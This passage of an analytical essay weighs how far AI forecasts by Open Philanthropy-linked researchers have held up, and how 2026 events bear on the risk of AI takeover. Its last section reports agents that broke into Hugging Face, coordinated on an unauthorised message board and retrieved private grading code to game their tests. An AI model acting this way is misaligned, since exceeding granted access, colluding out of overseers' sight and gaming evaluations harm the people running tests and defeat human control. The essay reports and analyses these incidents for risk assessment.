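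Commenters on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* offered some evidence against his view. One, who described the staff's thinking in detail, said that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at higher risks or earlier dates than those Yudkowsky complained about, and that many staff thought their grants could do more good in such cases. Another pointed out that outsiders had been much further off than Cotra, who had predicted that developers would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050.

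A third commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took seriously the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon, but they insisted on confidentiality because they feared that saying so would draw others into building AI without convincing them of the danger. This is one person's memory of an unnamed event. If it is accurate, published forecasts are a poor guide to what the funder's advisers believed, and their private estimates could have been too early even when the published ones were cautious.

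A late date for powerful AI could also have suited the funder. Open Philanthropy was holding money in reserve at the end of 2018, and a date around 2050 would have left plenty of time to spend it. So the low forecasts are good evidence against a bias towards exaggerating AI's speed, but they do not show that the organisation was free of pressure.

### From speed to danger

In 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that people who had taken short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct". The evidence supports this claim about how fast AI is developing, but it supports the funder's view of the danger much less, because someone can expect powerful AI soon and also expect people to keep control of it.

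Faster progress can still be a good reason to raise an estimate of the danger. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Suppose a funder accepts these figures, considers only those two cases, and after a year of fast progress raises its chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. Its estimate of catastrophe rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. A sceptic who agrees about the pace of AI but thinks both risks are a hundred times smaller would end the year at 0.068%. The year's progress does not show which of them is right about the risk at either pace.

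Forecasts of disaster are hard to score even when they specify a date. In January, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that during 2026 AI systems would escape human control so completely that even the American military could not stop them. Someone who put the chance at 0.05% would also have expected no such event that year. If neither changed their yearly estimate, it would take about 150 years without such an event to double the credibility of the lower estimate relative to the higher one.

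*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. That should help with questions about how fast AI will advance. The 2022 results are discouraging for questions about danger, because forecasters' short-term accuracy gave the institute almost no indication of whose view of long-term risk to trust.

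Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They think this is consistent with people seeking evidence that confirms their view when events are less likely to prove them embarrassingly wrong. But people who sincerely believe that only much more powerful AI will be dangerous should also give moderate near-term forecasts and alarming later ones. If Karger and colleagues are right, confirmation pressure would mainly affect estimates that cannot be checked against events, so a good record of forecasting AI progress would not reveal it.

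Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems when they know one another. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Yudkowsky, described a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which eight people forecast when AGI would arrive without seeing each other's answers. Five of their median dates fell between 2032 and 2035, and Ord thinks these dates have held up well. But colleagues who had read the same papers and talked to the same researchers were partly repeating one judgement. If AGI does arrive around 2034, they will deserve credit more for one good argument than for five separate forecasts. If that argument was wrong about the danger, they may all have been wrong about it.

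### Agents that broke the rules

Events in 2026 provided some evidence about the danger itself. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another case that month, in which five agents changed test settings and retrieved private grading code from the company's research computers.

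These cases bear most directly on Carlsmith's premise that some AI systems will seek power in ways their developers did not intend. The agents gained access nobody had given them and used it for their own purposes. Garfinkel's suggestion that developers might easily avoid such systems now looks less plausible. Aschenbrenner expected people to stay in control unless, among other things, many systems worked together to deceive them for a long time. Hundreds of agents did work together, but only for days.

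The cases are much weaker evidence about the later steps towards catastrophe. The agents wanted information about a test, which is far short of a lasting hold on resources, and the damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion dollars. People also found out and responded. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state sued the company. Carlsmith's superforecasters had expected society to contain early failures, and they could cite this response as support. If the incidents led them to double their 25% estimate for the premise about power-seeking, the product of their six estimates would rise only from about 0.2% to 0.4%.

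Some of the people interpreting these incidents have ties to the funder. METR, where Cotra works, and Redwood helped investigate the break-in, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. These ties are a reason to read their conclusions about motives carefully, but not to doubt that the break-in happened, since OpenAI called it a "warning shot" despite having an incentive to play it down.

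A larger accident might not settle the argument either. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. If an AI system's mistake brought down an electrical grid, a funder would learn little about whether AI systems will try to take power from people.
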